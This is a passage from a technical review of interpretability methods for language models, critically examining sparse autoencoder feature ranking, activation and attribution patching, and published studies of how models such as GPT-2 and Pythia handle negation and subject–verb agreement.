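
Here fᵢ is a vector for a word, rᵢ is a vector for its position, ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b map the result to the size of the model's activations. Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to the activations and calculated an SAE's encoder directly from it. The resulting SAEs scored 95–100%. In the formula, "lawyer as subject" and "chef as subject" share a position vector, but an SAE has a separate, unrelated entry for each. A role that the model represents once could therefore appear in the dictionary as 77 features, with no single feature for subjects.

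### Ranking features by when they are active

Once an SAE exists, the simplest way to select features with sentence pairs is to compare average activations. If s⁺ is the sentence with the phenomenon and s⁻ the one without it, feature j gets the score

Δⱼ = average over pairs of aⱼ(s⁺) − aⱼ(s⁻)

Ranking features requires one activation value per sentence, but a feature has a value at every token. Averaging over tokens is safe only if the two sentences being compared have the same length. Suppose a feature for "cat" has activation 3 at "cat" and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 1 in "The cat slept" and 0.6 in "The cat did not sleep", a difference due to sentence length rather than negation. Taking the maximum over tokens, or comparing at one chosen position, avoids this problem.

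Jing and colleagues use Δ only as a first filter in LinguaLens. They keep the quarter of features with the largest differences in either direction, then check how consistently each feature switches on. A feature counts as "on" in a sentence if its activation reaches a threshold, and the pairs give two probabilities:

- Probability of sufficiency (PS): among pairs where the feature is off without the phenomenon, the share where it is on with it.
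- Probability of necessity (PN): among pairs where the feature is on with the phenomenon, the share where it is off without it.

The final score is the harmonic mean of PS and PN, 2·PS·PN / (PS + PN), which is low if either is low. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then checks whether the activations of the ten best features fit the phenomenon.

Suppose that, in 50 pairs, a feature is on only with the phenomenon in 30 pairs, on in both sentences in 10, off in both in 8, and on only without the phenomenon in 2. Then PS = 30/38 = 0.79, PN = 30/40 = 0.75, and the score is 0.77. Written in terms of these counts, the harmonic mean simplifies to

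score = 2 × (on only with) / (2 × (on only with) + (on in both) + (off in both))

The score leaves out pairs where the feature is on only *without* the phenomenon. A feature that is on only with the phenomenon in 10 pairs and only without it in the other 40 would therefore get a perfect score of 1. The first filter also keeps large negative differences, so only the GPT-4o check could catch such a feature. Requiring a clearly positive Δ would be a simple fix.

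The threshold is another weak point. Jing and colleagues set it at the feature's median activation over the whole dataset, and count the feature as on if its activation is at or above that value. But most sparse features are inactive on most sentences, so their median is zero, and the rule, read literally, counts them as always on. Counting only activations above the median would solve this.

"Sufficiency" and "necessity" describe whether adding or removing the phenomenon switches the feature on or off, not whether the feature affects the model's output. The features selected for the dataset's four branches of linguistics had average scores between 0.64 and 0.86, depending on branch and language, so the model does have features whose activation tracks the linguistic phenomena.

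### LinguaLens's interventions

Jing and colleagues tested the effects of the selected features by changing their activations while Llama-3.1-8B generated text. They set a feature's activation to 10 to enhance the phenomenon, or to 0 to remove it. GPT-4o then judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent than in text generated without the change. As a control, they did the same with random features from the same layer. The table shows how often each intervention succeeded. The tests did not include the three phenomena covered in this report.

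| Phenomenon | Layer | Enhanced: selected / random | Removed: selected / random | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 12% / 4% | 48% / 44% | 8.3 |
| Linking verb | 18 | 52% / 24% | 48% / 40% | 22.9 |
| Causality | 22 | 32% / 20% | 40% / 36% | 12.0 |
| Simile | 26 | 72% / 52% | 48% / 52% | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 31 | 60% / 32% | 44% / 20% | 46.9 |

The combined score for politeness is the harmonic mean of two normalised effects, one for enhancement and one for removal. Enhancement raised the success rate from 32% to 60%, which is 28 of the 68 points by which it could have risen, so its normalised effect is 28/68 = 0.41. For removal, the difference between the selected and random features is 24 points, and dividing this by the selected features' own rate of 44% gives 24/44 = 0.55. The combined score is therefore 0.469, or 46.9 on the table's scale.

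Politeness scores highest partly because its control success rate is so low. Removing the politeness features succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with 20% for random features. For past tense, the rates were 48% and 44%. Many random features would be inactive anyway, so setting them to zero changes little. The 44% success rate for random features on past tense therefore suggests a lot of noise in the generated text or in GPT-4o's judgements.

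The samples are also small. Jing and colleagues report 50 trials per feature, averaged over three features for each phenomenon, although every rate in the table is a multiple of 4%, which is what 25 trials would produce. The difference between 48% and 44% is one text in 25 trials, or two in 50. Removal clearly beat the control only for politeness, so the paper's conclusion that all the features have clear causal effects is too strong. Jing and colleagues suggest that other features compensate when one is removed, which is plausible, but testing this would require removing several together.

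Enhancement worked better, but it may push the model into unnatural states. Across the English word-structure phenomena, which include past tense, the selected features' maximum activation averaged 0.35 at layer 8. If the two scales match, setting a past-tense feature to 10 makes it nearly 30 times as strong as that average maximum. Enhancement therefore shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model uses it at ordinary strength.

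### A search for features of ungrammaticality

Hardy and Padó used a similar ranking but tested more strictly whether the features were specific. They ranked features by how much more active they were on the ungrammatical sentence of each BLiMP pair, then set the top ones to zero, 15 of them in GPT-2. If these features mark violations, removing them should have three results:

- Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and by more than when random features are removed.
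- Grammatical sentences barely change: their log-probability moves by less than 0.05 on average, and no differently from the control.
- The model is left preferring the ungrammatical sentences on average, and more so than with random features removed.

Depending on the model, 6 to 13 of the 13 phenomena passed the first test with statistical significance, but only 0 to 6 passed the second. The only full pass was in GPT-2. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23. The features affect both kinds of sentence almost equally, so they do not specifically detect agreement errors. Using only the top feature did not solve this problem, and no feature was shared by all the phenomena.

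However, the strict tests make the result look somewhat more negative than it is. In GPT-2, the grammatical sentences for three phenomena moved by less than 0.05, but these phenomena failed the second test because the change differed significantly from the control. With thousands of pairs, small differences can be significant. The third test also depends on how strongly the model originally preferred the grammatical sentences. For ellipsis, removal helped ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones (0.38 against 0.29), but ellipsis failed because GPT-2's original preference was too large to reverse. The quantifier pairs showed a fairly selective effect, 0.44 against 0.13.

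Hardy and Padó give three possible explanations for their result: the ranking missed the right features, the SAEs never learned them as separate features, or the information is spread over several layers. A failed search with an SAE therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. When a feature for negation or the passive is chosen for its activation difference, removing it should also leave the model's behaviour on unrelated sentences unchanged.

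### Reconstruction error

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and what it leaves out may affect the model's predictions. When He and colleagues replaced the layer-15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B with their larger SAE's reconstruction, the model's loss rose by 0.162, which means it typically gave the actual next token about 15% less probability (e^−0.162 = 0.85). If the missing part includes polarity, none of the SAE's features will represent it.

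Researchers can remove feature j without the damage caused by reconstruction error if they subtract fⱼdⱼ from the original activation instead of replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction. This preserves everything the SAE failed to capture. Jing and colleagues, like Hardy and Padó, instead compared their interventions with a model that already had the SAE inserted. Both sides of that comparison include the reconstruction error, so the error alone can't explain the difference, but the results apply to a slightly degraded model.

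A different approach changes what the SAE learns. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. This should favour features that affect the model's output over features that account for a lot of variance in the activations.

### Split and absorbed features

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. He et al. found a feature for Brexit in their larger SAE, while the nearest match in the smaller ones was a general feature for historical movements. They take this as evidence that larger dictionaries contain new features. It also means that "the negation feature" may be one feature in a small dictionary and several in a large one, for instance separate features for "not", "never" and "nobody".

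Absorption is a more awkward version of this problem. Suppose an SAE has a general negation feature and a specific feature for "never". Both should be active whenever "never" occurs, which uses two of the allowed active features. The SAE can activate only one by adding the negation direction to the decoder vector for "never". The general feature then stays off at "never" and would appear to miss an obvious case, although the model may still represent the negation.

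Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce absorption. During training, the first few features have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then a larger group has to do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early features can't rely on specific ones later in the list, so they have to cover general concepts. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes an early feature from Gemma-2-2B that appears to track prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, though "very noisily". The post also warns that such features can be distorted in a different way, known as feature hedging.

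*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that Google used a version of Matryoshka training for its newer SAEs. Hardy and Padó tested three Gemma 3 models with those SAEs, and none of the 13 phenomena passed all the tests. This suggests that Matryoshka training alone does not produce clean grammatical features, although the strict tests may partly explain the result. A more direct response to feature splitting is to test groups of related features instead of expecting one feature to cover every case.

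### Massive activations

Some models have a few extremely large activations, often at the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. Their own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If the dominant direction has a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

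(unexplained share outside it) / (unexplained share overall) ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

An excellent overall figure can therefore hide a poor reconstruction of everything else, including grammar.

Massive activations also make the most "important" features unreliable. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same activations with different random starting values, and ranked features by how much removing them harmed predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

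The reason is that TopK SAEs can rebuild a large activation in many ways. For example, one feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 10 rebuilds the activation (10, 0) exactly. So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activation 8.33, because their second components cancel out. Removing one of the two leaves (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67), whose large second component was not in the original. The removed feature therefore seems very important, but most of the damage comes from breaking the cancellation.

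Delisle and Tan solve this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an SAE that is already trained, excluding features partly aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking works about as well.

They also tested whether the new ranking is better for switching a model between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 features to their values from a sentence with a different subject. An attempt succeeded only if the change worked for the subject but not for another noun in the sentence. With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding the affected features raised it to 9%, 32% and 4%, so most attempts still failed. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction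 is weaker, the success rate was 64–65% with either ranking.

The effect on published dictionaries depends on how their makers handled extreme activations. In a typical Llama Scope SAE, the unexplained share is almost the same with and without the dominant direction. In Gemma Scope 2, excluding that direction makes the share about twice as large. In Qwen-Scope, excluding it makes the share about 99 times as large on unfiltered text, but hardly changes it once extreme activations are removed. The Qwen Team removed these activations in training.

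Minimal pairs offer some protection against massive activations. If the massive activation is at the first token and both sentences start with the same word, it is identical in both and cancels out of Δ. Rankings based on the damage from removing a feature lack this protection. Reproducibility is still a broader problem, since only 44–68% of all features recurred in a second run even after the correction. A candidate negation feature should therefore turn up in more than one SAE. This can be checked with Gemma Scope 2, which includes some SAEs with different random starting values.

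### Simple baselines

Researchers still disagree about whether SAEs are useful enough to justify the extra work compared with simpler methods. Zhang and McCoy describe their efficacy as debated, and McDougall and colleagues list comparisons with simple baselines among the open problems. The latter also point out that a full set of SAEs takes much more compute to train than a probe or a steering vector, a single direction that researchers add to the activations.

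With 64 active components per token, Delisle and Tan's SAEs reconstructed the activations outside the dominant direction better than principal component analysis did. But better reconstruction does not guarantee better features. Delisle and Tan note that on the SAEBench benchmark, improving the balance between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably improve other measures, such as how well features detect known concepts.

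For a grammatical operation, the obvious baseline is the difference between the average activations of the two sets of sentences, measured at a matching position such as the full stop. It requires no SAE at all, and it is closely related to the SAE ranking. Since the decoder only adds up decoder vectors, the difference between the average reconstructions is

mean(x̂⁺) − mean(x̂⁻) = Σⱼ Δⱼ dⱼ

Apart from reconstruction error, the scores Δⱼ split the baseline direction into parts. For negation, that direction mixes the polarity of the clause with the added words and the changed verb form. An SAE is useful if it separates these into different features and if changing the polarity feature has a cleaner effect than adding the whole baseline direction. If the best features only work when added together, the baseline direction works as well with much less computation.

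## How does activation patching test whether a component is necessary or sufficient?

Ranking features by their activations only produces candidates. Activation patching tests whether a candidate affects what the model predicts.

### Three runs and a score

Take two prompts of equal length, "The cat is not asleep, so the cat is" and "The cat is now asleep, so the cat is". The first is the clean prompt, which just means that its behaviour is the one to explain, and the second is the corrupted prompt. The logit difference (LD) is the score for "awake" minus the score for "asleep". The experiment has three runs:

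1. Clean run: run the clean prompt and record the activations.
2. Corrupted run: run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Patched run: run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head at "asleep", with its value from the clean run.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* expresses the effect as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

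recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the recovery is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour.

High recovery is almost guaranteed at some positions, because an early-layer patch at a changed word practically swaps the word, and a late-layer patch at the final position practically swaps the answer. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, patched the residual stream of four models on short Python functions whose names or comments sometimes contradicted the code. Recovery was highest in those two places, with medians of 1.01 and 1.00. A few tokens in between also had an effect, mostly around layers 10 and 11, which is more informative.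 Their median recovery was 0.52, although this leaves out every position below 0.3.

Recovery is also unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. If the gap between them is 0.1 logits, a shift of 0.05 counts as a recovery of 0.5. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without pairs with small gaps.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also point out that a patch can make the two answers equally likely simply by damaging the model. In the cat example, this would move the logit difference from −1 to 0, which would count as a recovery of 0.25 even though the patch carried no information about negation. Checking the two logits separately helps detect this. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40,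 depending on where it started.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

A clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour if copying it into the corrupted run brings back "awake". It is necessary to maintain the behaviour if replacing it with the corrupted activation in the clean run makes "awake" disappear. Heimersheim and Nanda call these two tests denoising and noising, and stress that neither result implies the other.

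Suppose that two heads, A and B, both carry information about "not" to a later component, which raises the score for "awake". Both heads are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. The result of patching head A depends on whether the later component needs both heads or only one of them:

| | Needs both (A AND B) | Needs only one (A OR B) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy clean A into the corrupted run | no effect | "awake" comes back |
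| Copy corrupted A into the clean run | "awake" disappears | no effect |

If a behaviour needs both of two heads (AND), each head is necessary but not sufficient. The reverse is true if either head is enough (OR). A researcher who patches one head at a time in only one direction will miss both heads in one of these cases.

The choice of prompts also matters, because "sufficient" always means sufficient in combination with whatever the two prompts share. Predicting "awake" requires both "not" and "asleep", as in an AND, but restoring the information about "not" can be enough because "asleep" is in both prompts. If the corrupted prompt were "The cat is now hungry", restoring that information would not be enough, because "asleep" would be missing too.

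A late component can also be sufficient even when earlier components did much of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects both words and raises the score for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head alone has no effect, but restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's output.

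Real models contain something like an OR gate. When GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. If researchers disable them, backup heads that normally contribute little partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that contributes 2 logits in an ordinary run would appear to contribute only 0.6. A small effect in a necessity test is therefore poor evidence that a head is unimportant, unless the researchers also disable its possible backups.

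Restoring heads one at a time also misses known parts of this circuit. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* restored single heads after a name swap, only one of the three name movers stood out by logit difference. Other heads lower the correct answer's score, so breaking them improves performance. A proposed circuit can therefore match the model's full score while including only half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones.

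### Zeros, averages and real activations

Researchers can also remove a component's contribution without using a second prompt. Suppose a head writes 3 along some direction on negated sentences and 5 on affirmative ones, with equally many of each. On a negated sentence, there are three obvious replacements for the 3:

- Zero ablation uses 0. The head never produces this value, and the change also removes whatever it contributes to every sentence.
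- Mean ablation uses 4. This removes the information about polarity, but no sentence produces a 4 either.
- Counterfactual ablation uses 5, the value from a matching affirmative sentence. This is the same operation as patching in the necessity direction.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages pushes the model too far from activations that can occur. If later layers rely on the head always writing at least 3, a zero may break them for reasons unrelated to negation. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer counterfactual values, taken from a second prompt, in most situations, but these reveal only components that treat the two prompts differently. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't find the components that make the answer a country, because they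 matter equally for both prompts.

Zero ablation is easier to justify for SAE features because they are inactive on most tokens, so zero is an ordinary value for them. A value of zero may still be unusual in combination with the other active features.

Steering adds a direction at any strength the researcher chooses. In the example above, patching changes the head's value from 3 to 5, but steering could change it to 50, which raises the same doubt as the enhanced features in LinguaLens. Patching is the better test of whether the difference between 3 and 5 matters in ordinary sentences.

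### Following one path

Ordinary patching affects everything that comes after the patched component. Suppose restoring head A brings back "awake", and a later MLP layer, B, takes A's output as input. A may act through B, or it may raise "awake" directly while B only strengthens or weakens the result. Patching whole components can't distinguish these two cases.

Path patching lets the change reach only one target. Since the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can alter what B reads by exchanging a single term:

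new input to B = old input to B − old output of A + new output of A

B then computes a new output from this input, and only this change passes to the rest of the model. All components between A and B keep their old values. If the answer changes, the connection from A to B affects the answer. To test A's direct connection to the model's output, the researcher exchanges A's term only in the final sum.

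In the "Nobel Peace" example, clean paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron are enough to restore "Prize". But if everything else is corrupted, the path from the head to the neuron must also stay clean to keep "Prize". Restoring can therefore succeed with only a cross-section of a circuit, while corrupting everything outside a proposed circuit shows whether it includes all the parts the behaviour needs.

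### Patching a feature and keeping the error

Subtracting fⱼdⱼ from an activation removes feature j without adding any reconstruction error. To patch the feature instead, a researcher changes its activation from fⱼ to the value f′ⱼ that it has on the other sentence:

x′ = x + (f′ⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ

Subtracting an SAE feature's contribution from the activation vector x leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which can include some of the information the patch is meant to change. Suppose x = (3.2, 5.1), where the first number represents negation, and the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 5). Switching off a negation feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 3 gives (0.2, 5.1), so a little of the negation information remains. With a worse SAE, much more could remain, and the feature would seem less necessary than the negation information really is.

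### Estimating the effect of every feature at once

A dictionary with 32,000 features per layer has too many candidates for a separate run each. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that gives the gradient. If M is the measured output, such as a logit difference, and a patch changes an activation from a to a′, then

estimated effect = ∇ₐM · (a′ − a)

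The gradient ∇ₐM is the rate at which M changes for a very small change in a. The estimate assumes that this rate stays the same from a to a′. If M = a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 3, M rises by 8, but the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. If the patch moves a from 0 to 2, M rises by 4 but the estimate is 0, so it misses an important component.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared these estimates with real patching in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They also tested a correction that includes how quickly the gradient itself changes:

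corrected effect = ∇ₐM · δ + ½ δᵀHδ, with δ = a′ − a

H contains the second derivatives of M. In the toy example, the added term is 4, which makes both estimates exact. For larger patches, the correction can be applied in several small steps. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of real effects, for the five components with the largest real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
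|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, completing a range of years | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested |
| GPT-2, naming the recipient ("Mary") | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The estimates are good enough to find most of the important heads on some tasks but are badly wrong on others. The correction helps a lot in GPT-2 but hardly at all with facts in Pythia-410M, and a single large step can make the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, so looking at the patched component alone doesn't show whether its estimate is reliable.

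For example, L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) of GPT-2 belongs to the known circuit for naming the recipient and ranks 7th by real patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so keeping only the top 20 heads would have excluded it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. For L4H11 it was 1.32, far above their threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The score is useful for deciding which components to patch properly. However, the framework covers only single-token changes, so results could differ for pairs such as "slept" and "did not sleep".

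### Circuits made of sparse features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines these techniques to study subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The next verb should be "has" after "The girl that the teacher sees" and "have" after "The girls that the teacher sees". The two prompts differ in one word and align token by token, so agreement is much easier to patch than negation or the passive.

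They treated every SAE feature and every reconstruction error at each token position as a node in a graph. They estimated the effect of giving each node its value from the other prompt, using the average gradient at ten points between the two values. They kept the nodes with large effects and selected the connections between them in a similar way.

Two scores describe how good the resulting circuit is. Let m(C) be the model's performance when only circuit C works normally and every other node has its average value, m(M) the performance of the full model, and m(∅) the performance when all nodes have their average values. Then

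faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness applies the faithfulness formula to everything except the circuit, so its ideal value is 0. If the full model scores 3, the averaged model 0, the circuit 2.4 and the rest of the model 0.3, faithfulness is 0.8 and completeness is 0.1.

Faithfulness tests whether the circuit as a whole is sufficient, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. The AND and OR examples show why both tests are needed. With OR, a circuit containing only head A is perfectly faithful but fails the completeness test, because the rest of the model can still perform the task using head B. With AND, a circuit containing only A passes the completeness test but fails the faithfulness test.

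About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. When the nodes were individual neurons, explaining half of the performance took around 1,500 and 50,000 respectively. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the behaviour. These results are strong, but Marks and colleagues ignored the first third of each circuit when scoring it, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. The comparison with neurons also favours the features, since one error node can contain many dimensions of unexplained activity. Performance fell severely without the error nodes in the residual stream.

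Some of the hand-labelled features for agreement across a relative clause detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the clause, and others promote the matching verb form. The labelled circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21 in both models, so they account for about a fifth of the behaviour, and other mechanisms could produce the rest.

### Grammatical number and the limits of screening

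Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied the same kind of agreement but relied more on real patching. They measured the model's preference for singular or plural across 367 verbs to avoid confusing grammatical number with a preference for "is" over "are".

They patched features in both directions. In "The dogs in the park", they set a feature at "dogs" to its value at "dog" in "The dog in the park", and calculated what share of the gap between the two sentences this closed. Then they did the reverse. The table shows the strongest feature they found in each model's starting word vectors, for sentences such as "The man that the dog sees".

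| Model | Plural sentence made singular | Singular sentence made plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Nearly all the number features in these word vectors were high on plural nouns and low on singular ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural, with the singular as the default. The first column supports this for Pythia and Gemma, because removing a plural feature moves the model much of the way towards a singular verb. In Llama, however, adding the plural feature worked better than removing it, so the asymmetry did not hold there.

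Pythia's results also look somewhat like AND. Eight features passed the cutoff on these sentences. The shares of the gap closed by removing each one add up to 3.6, while the shares closed by adding each one add up to 0.79. If the features acted independently, the removal shares could not add up to more than three times the gap. It seems more likely that the model needs several of the features together, so removing one has a large effect and adding one has little.

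The gradient method missed important features here too. On sentences where the verb agrees with the noun inside the relative clause, it found only one of three plural features that had a strong effect when actually patched. In the starting word vectors of Gemma and Llama, it missed enough features that Solinsky and Pakhomov tested every one, 16,384 in one model and 32,768 in the other.

They also found a feature, 4:mlp:961, that can steer the output but isn't normally responsible for it. Setting it to a high value at the end of "The man that the dog sees" strongly promotes plural verbs. But in ordinary runs, its value there depends on whether "dog" is plural, while the next verb has to agree with "man". They therefore require a candidate to have clearly separate values in the two kinds of sentence without intervention.

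Another feature helps explain agreement errors. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but Pythia also copies plural information from "boys" to every word of the clause. Ablating the feature that carries this information increased the model's preference for the correct, singular verb, so a search only for features whose removal makes agreement worse would miss it.

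The method failed when Solinsky and Pakhomov tried to explain why information from the subject reaches the verb. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing their key vectors with a query vector from the current position. Solinsky and Pakhomov chose one head that carried 56% of the effect between a plural-noun feature and a plural-verb feature, then removed each of 1,024 SAE features from its query vector. Removing 113 of the features (11.0%) cut the effect by more than half, but so did removing 119 random directions (11.6%). Without this control, the 113 features would have looked like a real finding.

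These SAEs reconstructed the query and key vectors unusually well, which is further evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. This matters for negation because knowing that a head copies "not" doesn't explain how it picks the word that "not" applies to.

### A test case: negation in GPT-2 Small

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, claim to have found heads that are both necessary and sufficient for negation. They built 12,000 sentence pairs from eight templates, but searched for the heads with pairs about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They used 938 of these to choose the heads and 402 to test them. Their score compares the probability of the same target word after the affirmative and the negated beginning of a sentence:

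NES = log P(target | affirmative) − log P(target | negated)

To find the heads, they copied each head's output from the affirmative run into the negated run, at the last token before the target. The strongest effects were in layers 4 to 6, particularly in heads L5H11 and L4H4. Next they set the outputs of the top heads to zero in the negated run, and the score rose. They then gave those heads their activations from the affirmative run, a step they call "rescue", and the score rose further.

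The first difficulty is how to interpret the sign of the score. Al Mofael and colleagues count a negative score as correct and a positive one as a failure, which makes sense if the target is a word that only the negated sentence makes true. But if the target after "Paris is the capital of" is "France", a good model should assign "France" a lower probability once "not" is added, and the score should be positive. The average for their capital-city template is 2.04, so the target is typically about 7.7 times as probable without the negation (e^2.04 = 7.7). They report a failure rate of 100% for this template, but if the targets were true completions, the same result would mean that negation shifted every prediction in the right direction.

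The result doesn't show that the heads are necessary, whichever way the sign is read. If positive scores are failures, GPT-2 already fails on 60% of the ability pairs, so there is little correct behaviour for the heads to be necessary for. If positive scores are correct, removing the heads strengthens the effect of negation. The score may also rise only because ablation damages the model, since ablation changes only the negated run and anything that makes the target less probable there raises the score. A logit difference between two candidate answers would be more informative, but it would also need a check for damage.

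The rescue has a different problem. If the affirmative activations fully determined the prediction in the negated run, the target would have the same probability in both runs and the score would be 0. The ability template averages 0.96, so successfully inserting affirmative information should lower the score towards 0, but the score rose. Unless the test pairs are very different from the template as a whole, the intervention moved the prediction further from the affirmative one. Al Mofael and colleagues conclude that the heads carry an affirmative signal, but it is hard to see how this result shows that.

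To show that the heads are sufficient for negation, an experiment would have to copy their activations from the *negated* run into the affirmative run and get the negated prediction. Even a rescue that worked as intended would not show this. Copying affirmative activations into a negated run tests whether the heads' negated activations are necessary.

Ablating the same heads had the opposite effect on xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs. The average score fell from 0.762 to 0.755, and the rescue raised it to 0.764. The paper defines a lower score as better handling of negation, so ablation slightly improved it on xNot360 and worsened it in the templates. However, the paper suggests the reverse, that ablation slightly harms the handling of negation on xNot360 and can help it in the templates. The effect on xNot360 is also tiny, since a drop of 0.007 corresponds to a change of about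 0.7% in the target's probability.

Better evidence shows that the chosen heads influence what GPT-2 predicts in the ability sentences. Ablating random heads had little effect, and copying a run's own activations back into it changed nothing, so the intervention was working properly. The score also rose for all five forms of negation, including "never" and "can't". But if the target is the verb, the last token before it is "can" in one run and something like "cannot" in the other, so the heads may only be responding to that word, without representing that the clause is negated.

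*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as a combination of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. For the GPT-2 heads, the effect of ablation carries over to new sentences from the same template but reverses on other text. Layers 4 to 6 are a reasonable place to look for negation, but there is little evidence yet for either necessity or sufficiency. A better test would use two competing answers, such as "awake" and "asleep", and copy the heads' activations in both directions between "The cat is not asleep" and "The cat is now asleep".

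## How do language models compute the answer to a negated prompt?

Two 2026 studies traced negation through models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Both measured the model's preference between two answers, which Al Mofael and colleagues did not do in GPT-2. The two studies largely agree on how information about "not" reaches the end of the prompt, but disagree on whether the model then mainly promotes a right answer or suppresses the wrong one.

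### Suppression and construction

In a factual prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" can each raise the score of "Italy" independently, and the model only has to add up their contributions. Zhou and colleagues point out that "not" can't work like this. It can go with any phrase, so by itself it says nothing about which answer is right. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", it only helps in combination with "amphibian". They consider two ways of combining them:

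- Suppression: the model raises the scores of animals in general and lowers those of amphibians, which leaves "dog" ahead of "frog".
- Construction: the model builds a representation of "not an amphibian". Together with "animal", this representation raises the scores of answers such as "dog".

If the model works by suppression, the components that handle negation should lower the scores of words related to amphibians, and removing those components should mainly restore the score of "frog". If it works by construction, they should raise the scores of suitable alternatives, and removing them should mainly lower the score of "dog". The words they promote should then also depend on what the prompt excludes. For example, "not a gas" might promote "solid", but "not a solid" should promote something else.

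### Two kinds of negated prompt

Zhou and colleagues put each of 162 questions into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. They wrote half the questions by hand and had GPT-4 generate the rest. The affirmative prompts have "indeed" where the negated ones have "not", as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", so both prompts in a pair have the same number of words.

The six models preferred the right answer on 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but on only 45–58% of the negated ones. Averaging scores over several right answers and several wrong ones per prompt raised accuracy on the negated prompts only to 53–64%. The logit difference still shifted in the right direction in nearly every pair, but "not" may not cause the whole shift. Part of it may come from "indeed" raising the logit of "frog", because "indeed" emphasises that the animal is an amphibian.

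The other study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* by Yoon, Lim and colleagues, uses questions with one known answer, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" The questions come from six existing benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images. Fixed grammatical rules inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question, producing 126,756 pairs of original and negated questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then checked the pairs and rejected 17% of them, often because "never" had added a meaning about time. This left 105,048 pairs.

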